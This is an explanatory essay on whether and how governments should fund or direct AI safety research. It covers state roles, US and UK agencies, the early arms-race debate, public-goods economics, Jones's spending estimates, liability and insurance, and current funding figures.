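# Should governments fund and direct the development of safe AI?

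## What would it mean for a government to fund or direct safe AI development?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend), evaluation (measuring what a system can do and how it behaves) and safeguards against misuse. The systems that worry people most come from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies do their own safety research, but they also compete with each other, and much of the benefit of safe AI goes to people who never pay them for it, which is the standard reason for government intervention.

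Many people in the AI field are uneasy about government funding or direction because the armed forces and spy agencies are among the parts of government most interested in powerful AI. How serious that worry is depends a good deal on what the government would do.

### Four roles

A state can act as funder, tester, customer or director, and people who argue about "government involvement" in AI often have different roles in mind.

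As a funder, a government pays for research or supplies the computing power for it, and leaves the work to others. Britain's AI Security Institute does this by awarding grants. As a tester, a government examines models that others have built. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. As a customer, a government buys AI and sets the terms for its own use. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, describes one example, USAi, a platform on which US agencies try out and adopt generative AI.

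A government directs AI development when it owns or commands it, and clear current examples are hard to find. The nearest American one is probably the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes as a partnership between 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The mission aims to apply AI to scientific problems. The state picks the problems and organises the partners, but it does not own the companies. A government-run project to build advanced AI would go much further, as would nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of the companies or their key assets.

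It is useful to distinguish these roles because arguments about one often fail for another. If military secrecy would wreck a government-run project, that is no reason to oppose grants to universities. Likewise, the case for public grants doesn't support letting a ministry decide when a model is ready for release. The roles sometimes overlap. The AI Security Institute both funds and tests, and a large enough customer can direct a supplier through its contracts. Such direction is part of what people mean by "soft" nationalisation, in which a government controls a company through contracts, law and oversight without owning it.

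### The agencies

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, runs the American armed forces. Its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative technology. President Eisenhower created DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and its 2026 budget is about $4.3 billion. Its nearly one hundred programme managers mostly pay companies and universities to do the research. This funding produced the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. In 1973 Congress restricted the agency's research money to projects with a direct military application. The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

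IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, copies the DARPA model for the intelligence services. It sets a technical problem, pays academic and industrial teams to compete on it, and scores them on the same measures. Most of its research is unclassified and openly published.

IARPA belongs to the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies and is the president's main adviser on intelligence. The present director is Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer who took office in August 2026. Two months later Trump also made him head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's part in it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The force coordinates policy and is not a laboratory. The "super intelligence" in its name means artificial intelligence.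 Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that makes federal agencies use the new term instead of the old one but keeps the old legal definition, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

On the civilian side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is responsible for measurement and technical standards, including the country's official time. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) also credits it with setting American standards for data encryption and the internet. A small centre inside NIST began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that its main tasks stayed more or less the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing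 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the name it has had since the September order. Most of the literature uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

CAISI still does ordinary public work. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. But its position is insecure. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year and cites two former officials who said a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. By then the centre had lost two directors within a year and stopped publishing some of its findings.

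The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the UK's science department and has more than 100 technical staff. Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. ARIA uses many of DARPA's methods but does not report to a defence ministry.

### The early debate

None of the civilian AI bodies existed when people first argued about this. Between about 2010 and 2014, a few small non-profits and some sympathetic academics did the research on the safety of advanced AI. The best known of the non-profits was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Nobody expected a ministry to pay for this research, and people discussed governments mainly as actors that would one day notice what AI could do.

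In about 2013, Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering, argued in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that there was a decent chance a government would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. He reasoned that advanced AI is a threat to national security, and that a military would have to be very naive to let private firms develop it indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate the project from Google or Goldman Sachs at some point, unless it was already secretly ahead of them.

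Tomasik allowed that private developers might escape government control if AI improved so suddenly that nobody foresaw it, if they stayed hidden for long enough, or if they moved to a country beyond the reach of the great powers. A commenter added that governments might fail to notice until it was too late.

More than a decade later, the confiscation Tomasik predicted has not happened. The US government sees unreleased models through agreements that companies sign with CAISI. This counts only slightly against his argument, since he gave no date and "indefinitely" could cover a long time. Almost no amount of private development could refute the argument, which is a weakness.

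Tomasik's main fear was a race between states, more than state ownership itself. In such a race, each state would skimp on safety to improve its odds of winning. He quoted a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had raised the issue with cadets and staff at West Point. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

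The economist James Miller replied with passages from his book *Singularity Rising* (2012) that take the same argument further. Miller argued that a country with an obedient "ultra-intelligence" could control everything and immediately shut down its rivals' projects. He concluded that rivals would therefore develop AI as fast as they could, even if they knew that haste might destroy the world. He compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

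Miller dramatised this as a series of speeches by a US president to his generals. In one, the Chinese programme consists of only twenty software engineers, so American spies have little hope of getting into it. The president considers mutual inspection, realises that each side would show the other a fake programme, and orders his own people to hurry. In the grimmest speech he believes that a Chinese AI would have a 20% chance of extinguishing mankind. He orders a nuclear strike, partly so that his own team can then take a decade over making its system safe. That president cares about safety a great deal, and it does not help. (The twenty engineers have aged badly: frontier models now need large data centres, which are much harder to hide.)

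Others in the thread doubted that governments could build AGI. One asked whether governments had ever been good at innovative software, given their trouble with simple database websites. Those who disagreed said that the Pentagon's research agency had invented the internet, that the NSA had led the world in cryptography, and that governments are rich enough to hire the best people. Sceptics replied that beyond a certain salary good engineers care more about what they work on and with whom, and would take $150,000 at Google over $200,000 from the state. They added that an organisation that does not depend on sales gets little practice in recognising talent.

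This exchange was inconclusive, partly because it confused funding with directing. ARPA funded the internet's forerunner but left much of the work to outside teams, so the example shows that the state can fund well but is poor evidence that it could direct a software project from within. The NSA's cryptography is better evidence for that, though it comes from one specialised field. The stronger reply was that governments don't need to outperform companies, because they can forbid private development, as they already do with advanced weapons. If so, a government's competence affects how well a state project would go more than whether one happens.

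One participant thought state development might be preferable to a "Wild West" of private groups, since two governments can deal with each other repeatedly and punish cheating, while many firms can hardly coordinate. But another expected an existing, well-funded part of the state, such as the military or an intelligence service, to build the AI and give it that agency's own narrow goals, like making a superweapon, spying on an enemy premier, or putting down a revolution.

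### The dilemma

That last comment, added to the economic case for public money, gives the problem in roughly its modern form:

1. Safety research is underfunded, because those who pay for it capture only part of the benefit.
2. The state can pay for more of it, and can use the law to coordinate developers who would otherwise race.
3. Much of the state's work on AI runs through military and intelligence bodies.
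4. Those bodies put advantage over rivals, and secrecy, ahead of safety.
5. So state involvement may harm the very safety it pays for.

The following sections test each premise in turn. The argument may also fail even if every premise is true, because "the state" can refer to different bodies in different premises. Premise 2 is true of any treasury or science ministry, while premises 3 and 4 concern defence ministries and spy agencies. The conclusion follows only if the money passes through those agencies or they can take over what it funds. A grant from Britain's science department to a university does not obviously meet either condition.

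In the United States, the civilian and security sides of government are closer together. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Clayton shares the leadership of the force with the Under Secretary of War for research and engineering and others. CAISI is a civilian body, but its agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings, where only people with a security clearance can see the results. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a NIST consortium on AI measurement has a group that will work with IARPA on the flaws of language models, with intelligence analysis in mind. These links do not show that military or intelligence agencies control the civilian work, but they do show that a civilian body may not be fully separate from those agencies.

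Premise 4 is about motives, and officials have been fairly open about theirs. In a statement reproduced in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, Cameron Stanley, who leads AI efforts at the Pentagon, said his office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Still, a government that wants an advantage can also want safety, up to a point. An army has no use for a weapon that ignores its orders, and the machine in Miller's book was supposed to be obedient. A defence ministry might gladly pay for alignment in the sense of making a system do what its operators intend. It would have weaker reasons to care whether outsiders can check the work, or whether the operators' intentions are good.

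Finally, "may harm" in the conclusion should mean that state involvement leaves safety worse than it would otherwise have been, because companies left alone also race and keep secrets. A grant programme could easily avoid harm in this sense even if a government-run project did not.

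## Why might safety research need public money?

The first premise of the dilemma, that safety research gets too little private money, comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is one that anyone can use without leaving less for others, and whose provider can't easily exclude people who don't pay. Clean air is the textbook example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds a stable climate and a low risk of world war, and examines whether the safe development of AI is also a public good.

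Suppose a company works out how to tell when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes the method. Its rivals can copy the method at little cost, and it still works just as well for the company. Even people who have never used an AI system become slightly safer, but the company can't charge them for it. The company will therefore weigh the cost of the research only against the benefit to its own products. As Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, economists find such spillovers more often with intangible assets like algorithms than with other kinds, and the costs of exploratory research come up front. Together, spillovers and upfront costs are the standard reason for public research grants.

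The company could keep the method secret instead. That would give it an advantage over its rivals, but it still couldn't charge bystanders, and the method would protect them only against that company's models.

### A worked example

An ordinary product is worth buying if its value to the buyer exceeds its price. Everybody gets the use of the same public good, so it is worth funding if its total value to all the people it affects exceeds its cost. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this rule its modern form in 1954.

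Suppose the deception method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of three developers and 100 to everyone else combined. The total benefit is 112, so the method is worth developing. But a developer that paid for it alone would spend 10 to get 4, so none of them funds it.

The three developers could split the cost, since together they gain 12. Each would pay 3⅓ and gain ⅔ overall. But all three would have to join, because any two gain only 8 between them, so each might hold out for a smaller share. If the method were worth 3 to each developer instead of 4, no deal among them would be possible, even though the total benefit would still be 109. Everyone else gains 100, but divided among many millions of people that is too little for any of them to organise a collection, and each would do best if the others paid. A government can get around this by taxing them, and it needn't cover the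 whole cost. With a grant of 7, a single developer would pay the other 3 for something worth 4.

Governments can free-ride on each other in the same way, since a method that American taxpayers fund also protects people in Brazil. This need not stop a large country from paying. If only a quarter of the outside benefit went to Americans, their benefit of 25 would still exceed the cost of 10. Blomquist and colleagues think some states may be in this position and call them a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson.

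The argument depends on the 100, which is made up. If outsiders gained nothing, the total would be 12 and the developers could arrange the funding among themselves. There are good theoretical reasons to think the true figure is large, but little direct evidence. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It based its case for underinvestment on economic theory and on other industries with high fixed costs and strong network effects, and it acknowledged that a company that releases risky models may lose its users' trust.

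### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate the benefit of reducing the worst risk, human extinction. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure scales up what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and isn't a price for any particular person. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person, which is more than US output per head of about $85,000 a year. If the risk arrives some time in the next ten or twenty years, this one-off sum, spread over that period, comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

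That calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones also built a model in which it may remove only part. In the model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety. Extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of some years, and spending on safety makes it less likely. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption would be worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. Jones rearranges this condition as

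$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, which makes *v* about 180. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value for *η*. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

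The full version replaces the guess about *η* with a curve, on which the risk falls as spending rises but never drops below a floor that money can't touch. With the baseline inputs, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes the inputs one at a time:

| Input | Baseline | Changed to | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
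| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| | | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9 |
| Share of that removable risk gone after spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |
| Weight on future people | none | one generation | 29.5 |

He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

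The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, the best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is ten times smaller or if spending is five times less effective. Nobody has good evidence on how effective it is. Jones's 50% figures are placeholders, and his simulations vary them across almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

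Jones's formula also implies that the returns to spending fall slowly. The dollar that brings spending up to 1% of GDP does about 93% as much good as the first dollar. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school. It is hard to believe that a research field could absorb that much with so little waste. The result is more plausible if the spending includes things other than research. Jones draws a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The US response cost about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. The cost of slowing the release of risky systems would presumably count as well.

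Growiec and Prettner also reach a large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, even at the low risk estimates of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. But they assume that the payment makes AI certainly safe, so the 10% is the value of guaranteed safety. Their conclusion that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal" follows only if the research works.

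Critics have attacked the other inputs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. Jones could reply with a survey he cites, in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these are opinions about something that has never happened. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) pointed out that global health charities save lives for far less than $10 million each. That objection is strong for a philanthropist who can give anywhere, but weaker for a US agency, which already uses the $10 million figure for its other safety rules.

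In Jones's model, one person represents all of society, so nobody can free-ride. The model estimates how much a country should spend, but the public-good argument is still needed to explain why companies wouldn't spend that much on their own.

### What companies would pay for anyway

Some safety research needs public money much less than the rest. Language models make things up, which makes customers in finance and other high-stakes work reluctant to use them, so a company that fixed the problem would win a lot of business. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of this kind of safety work, since the accidents are frequent and directly harm customers.

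Companies' commercial incentive to build filters against misuse is less clear. A filter that blocks fraud, for example, mostly protects people who are not the company's customers. But a scandal hurts sales, and *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to attract customers.

Even where customers pay for safety, a developer may supply too little of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. But the developer and the agencies bargain over the fee, and the developer captures only part of the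 value it creates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. This is a milder version of the problem in the worked example, because those who benefit are paying customers.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the commercial case for safety research is weakest. Trout argues that preventing a rare disaster gives a company no dependable edge over its competitors, and a startup under pressure to grow can't wait for long-term benefits. Trout's examples of neglected work include systems with formally verifiable safety guarantees, which would take scientific breakthroughs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) had suggested others: models that perform worse but are easier to understand, and models that researchers train to behave badly in order to study them.

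Trout offers only suggestive evidence that companies neglect this work. He cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, which fits his view that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But respondents did not have to divide a budget, and none of this evidence measures spending.

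Even people who doubt most of the case for government intervention in AI can accept a version of the public-good argument. AI research as a whole has plenty of private money, and Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, find it hard to believe that there is overall underinvestment. They warn that governments are bad at picking winning technologies, and they say that there are no reliable estimates of the cost or probability of an AI catastrophe. But they support federal funding for academic AI research because its benefits spill over to others, and they want NIST to develop ways of measuring AI.

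### Would more money buy more safety?

Money is of limited use without good people to spend it on. MATS Research, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that safety organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones, and that AI automation was making the shortage worse by raising the standard a human has to meet to be useful. The careers charity 80,000 Hours writes in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the best people in a field are often considerably more productive than their peers. If so, doubling the budget could well produce much less than double the progress.

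Britain's AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its grant scheme, the Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. Those numbers don't show whether the rejected proposals were any good. Money can also increase research capacity over time, by paying for computing power now and for the years junior researchers need to become senior ones. That takes steady funding. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

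Public money might also replace private money, which economists call crowding out. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety, but Tsoy's model illustrates how it could happen. Suppose each travel agency wants 10 units of safety. If the developer supplies 4, the agency adds 6 of its own, and if the developer supplies 7, the agency adds only 3. The total stays at 10 until the developer supplies more than that. The developer in the model is a company, but agencies would probably respond the same way to a government that supplied the same safety work for free. A subsidy that lowers the cost of the agencies' own safety work, however, raises the total as long as they are doing some.

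This is a good reason to keep grants away from work that companies already want. In the worked example, no developer was spending anything on the deception method, so a grant had no company money to displace, but it could still displace the efforts of small non-profits. The Foundation for American Innovation worried about this in 2023, and proposed that existing alignment groups should have a large say in a government project's priorities, or even run it. Sometimes private money adds to public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, though it might have spent the same sum on safety anyway.

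### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is an alignment technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies have refined it for years, and it remains central to their best systems. Blomquist and colleagues call the general problem "safety-capability entanglement", and add that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work. If a safety method also speeds up the development of systems that nobody can yet control, its net value to the public could be far lower than its value as a safeguard, or even negative.

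Companies will themselves fund most research that improves products, so a government that looks for work of low commercial value will avoid much of this problem, but not all of it. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay proposed that the state build models far more powerful than private companies could then afford, because such models had no obvious commercial value. The aim was to find dangers early under secure conditions, but the essay acknowledged that the project might create a superintelligence by accident. No one has measured how much safety research speeds up AI on balance, and the effect surely differs a great deal between, say, tests for dangerous capabilities and new training methods.

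### Making developers pay instead

Governments could also correct the incentive by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the method in the example would prevent 100 of harm to outsiders, and each of the three developers is responsible for a third of it. Full liability would raise the method's value to each developer from 4 to about 37. Any one of them would then have reason to pay the 10 alone, so no subsidy would be needed.

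Real liability is weaker than this. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so a disaster that costs a hundred times its assets is financially no worse for it than one that just bankrupts it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability can also discourage companies from sharing knowledge, which matters if knowledge is the public good in question. Drawing on experience with cyber insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies facing lawsuits may prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and may hide what they learn from accidents to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

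Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they own jointly. The insurer would gain from anything that made all its members safer, so it would have a reason to fund shared research. He takes the idea partly from American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up an institute that inspects plants and conducts research, and their mutual insurer covers only the institute's members. But such an insurer would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its members' current products, and Trout still considers public grants essential for exploratory research.

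Regulation could also set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never reduces safety investment and raises it if set high enough, at little cost to the state, although a very strict rule could drive the developer out of the market. He assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic. He also assumes that the regulator knows what to require, but nobody knows that yet for the hardest safety problems. Somebody has to pay to invent new safety methods before a rule can make every company adopt them.

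Jones raises the possibility of combining the two approaches by taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. Developers would then bear the cost, and the money could fund work that none of them would have chosen. Governments would still have to pick which research to support.

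## How much money does safety research get now, and who pays?

If the economic argument is right, safety research will be short of money. The relevant figures are scattered across budgets and press releases, cover different periods, and often combine research on AI systems with defences against people who misuse them. They still show who the main funders are and very roughly how much they pay.

### The United States

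The American government's fiscal year begins in October. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the standards institute NIST no less than $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, its testing centre. CAISI had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. This brings its money for the year to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder, the charity Coefficient Giving, is also a large funder of safety research.)

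Some of this money pays for work other than safety research. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the same agreement directs NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, which is closer to gathering intelligence on competitors.

NIST wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The starting figure is $1 million higher than the one Congress set. The larger budget would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of Chinese models, but the first aims Gates and Szakal give are faster innovation and American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They don't mention alignment. The budget request that includes this increase would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

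Congress has so far offered less. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies report* (2026) allows CAISI up to $15 million, some of which must go to grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law keeps the programmes it covers largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, so CAISI presumably still gets about $10 million a year.

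A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to vote the money. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed closer to $100 million, which is ten times what it gets now. He had proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat would have supported him.

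The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, is another possible source. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million for academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided some of the money. Future grants of this kind depend heavily on the foundation's total budget. The president asked Congress to cut that budget by nearly 55% in fiscal 2027, and the House bill would cut it by about 20%, to $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate committee's bill would provide $8.8 billion.

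The American government is willing to spend heavily on AI, so the small sums for safety reflect its low priority rather than a lack of money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge 500 times CAISI's yearly appropriation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has requested $46 billion in the defence budget for government-owned AI infrastructure.

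### Britain

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million ($800 million) of funding, mostly to defend against threats from AI. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) lists where the money will go, and most of it is not for research on AI systems themselves. At least £165 million is for biological defence, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £130 million is for cyber defence. About £200 million is for other things, such as British robotics companies, a chip design academy, regional mayors and research on AI's economic effects. AISI gets an extra £120 million, a fifth of the package.

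Counting the whole £600 million as safety research would overstate the British contribution about fivefold. The defences may well be worth the money. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But repairing a website protects it against human hackers as well as AI, and does nothing to make an AI system follow its users' intentions.

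AISI's budget covers several kinds of work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, to test safeguards against misuse. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000, also covers misuse and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's £27 million Alignment Project focuses more directly on alignment. Safeguarded AI, a programme of about £59 million at the research agency ARIA, does too, and looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits.

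The similarly named Laboratory for AI Security Research has a different purpose. Sims reported in the magazine *Security Matters* that the government wanted it to promote cyber resilience and economic growth. It began in 2024 with £8.22 million and partners that include GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times that of CAISI, its counterpart in the much richer United States, with more than three times the staff. If the comparison is with CAISI's $15 million, AISI has a little under $90 million a year before the new money. Press reports gave no period for the extra £120 million, but spread over three years it would raise AISI's budget by about 60%. The £120 million is still small beside the £1.6 billion that Britain's main public research funder plans to spend on AI of all kinds over four years, according to DSIT's *UK backs new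 AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*.

### Charities and companies

The largest recent sum for alignment came from a charity, Coefficient Giving, which awarded $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a non-profit started the month before. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The article puts the grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a new non-profit. The grant is also 16 times one year's appropriation for CAISI, although Resolution will probably spend it over several years.

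*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that Resolution wants to use the money to have AI systems do much of the work of alignment theory, alongside human researchers, and to combine this with experiments that don't require large training runs. The grant has a base of $108 million, part of which Resolution will pass on to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, which a legislature would find very hard to match.

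Resolution expects far more philanthropy to follow, from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. The forecast comes from an organisation that hopes to raise more money, but if it comes true, alignment research could find funds much more easily. It would also depend more on fortunes tied to the AI companies. A fall in the companies' value could reduce donations, and donors with large stakes might be slower to fund research that would delay a profitable product. Public money has political risks, as the proposed NSF cuts show, but a field with both kinds of funder is less exposed to the risks of either.

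The biggest gap in the funding data is what AI companies themselves spend on safety. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI writes that it invests "heavily" in safety research, which tells outsiders very little about the amount. A figure would also depend on what the company counted as safety. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes products both better and safer, so an accountant could reasonably record its cost as either product development or safety research.

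The missing figure could change the total considerably. Anthropic had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, according to Collins. If it spent 5% of that on safety, an illustrative share, that would be $600 million, more than the table's subtotal of about $550 million for safety research and testing.

Companies also give in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The offer probably costs the companies much less than that, because they set the price of the credits. It also supports biological defence rather than AI safety research.

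### The sums side by side

The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate Collins gives, about $1.34 to the pound. The figure for AISI's existing budget is the estimate derived from Transformer's comparison.

| Payer | Amount | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | up to $10m | fiscal 2026 | CAISI: testing and standards |
| US Technology Modernization Fund | $10m loan | two years | CAISI |
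| UK government | just under $90m | each year | AISI: testing, research and grants |
| UK government | £120m ($161m) | announced October 2026 | extra money for AISI |
| UK government, OpenAI and others | £27m ($36m) | first round of grants | Alignment Project |
| UK government | £5m ($7m) | one programme | Challenge Fund: misuse and critical systems |
| UK government, through ARIA | about £59m ($79m) | several years | Safeguarded AI |
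| Coefficient Giving | $108m, plus $52m on conditions | announced July 2026 | Resolution: alignment |
| **Subtotal** | **about $550m** | **mixed** | **safety research and testing** |
| US Congress | about $45m | fiscal 2026 | NIST's other AI research and measurement |
| UK government | at least £165m ($221m) | announced October 2026 | biological defence |
| UK government | £130m ($174m) | announced October 2026 | cyber defence |

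The subtotal leaves out smaller donors, other countries and what the companies spend on their own safety research. It is also inflated, because it counts multi-year funding as if it were all spent in one year, and it may count some of AISI's grants twice. About half of the subtotal is clearly for alignment, and nearly three-fifths of that half comes from one charity. The American government directly contributes $20 million, half of it as a loan.

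Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The $550 million is less than 0.08% of that. Adding the British money for biological and cyber defence would raise the share to only about 0.13%.

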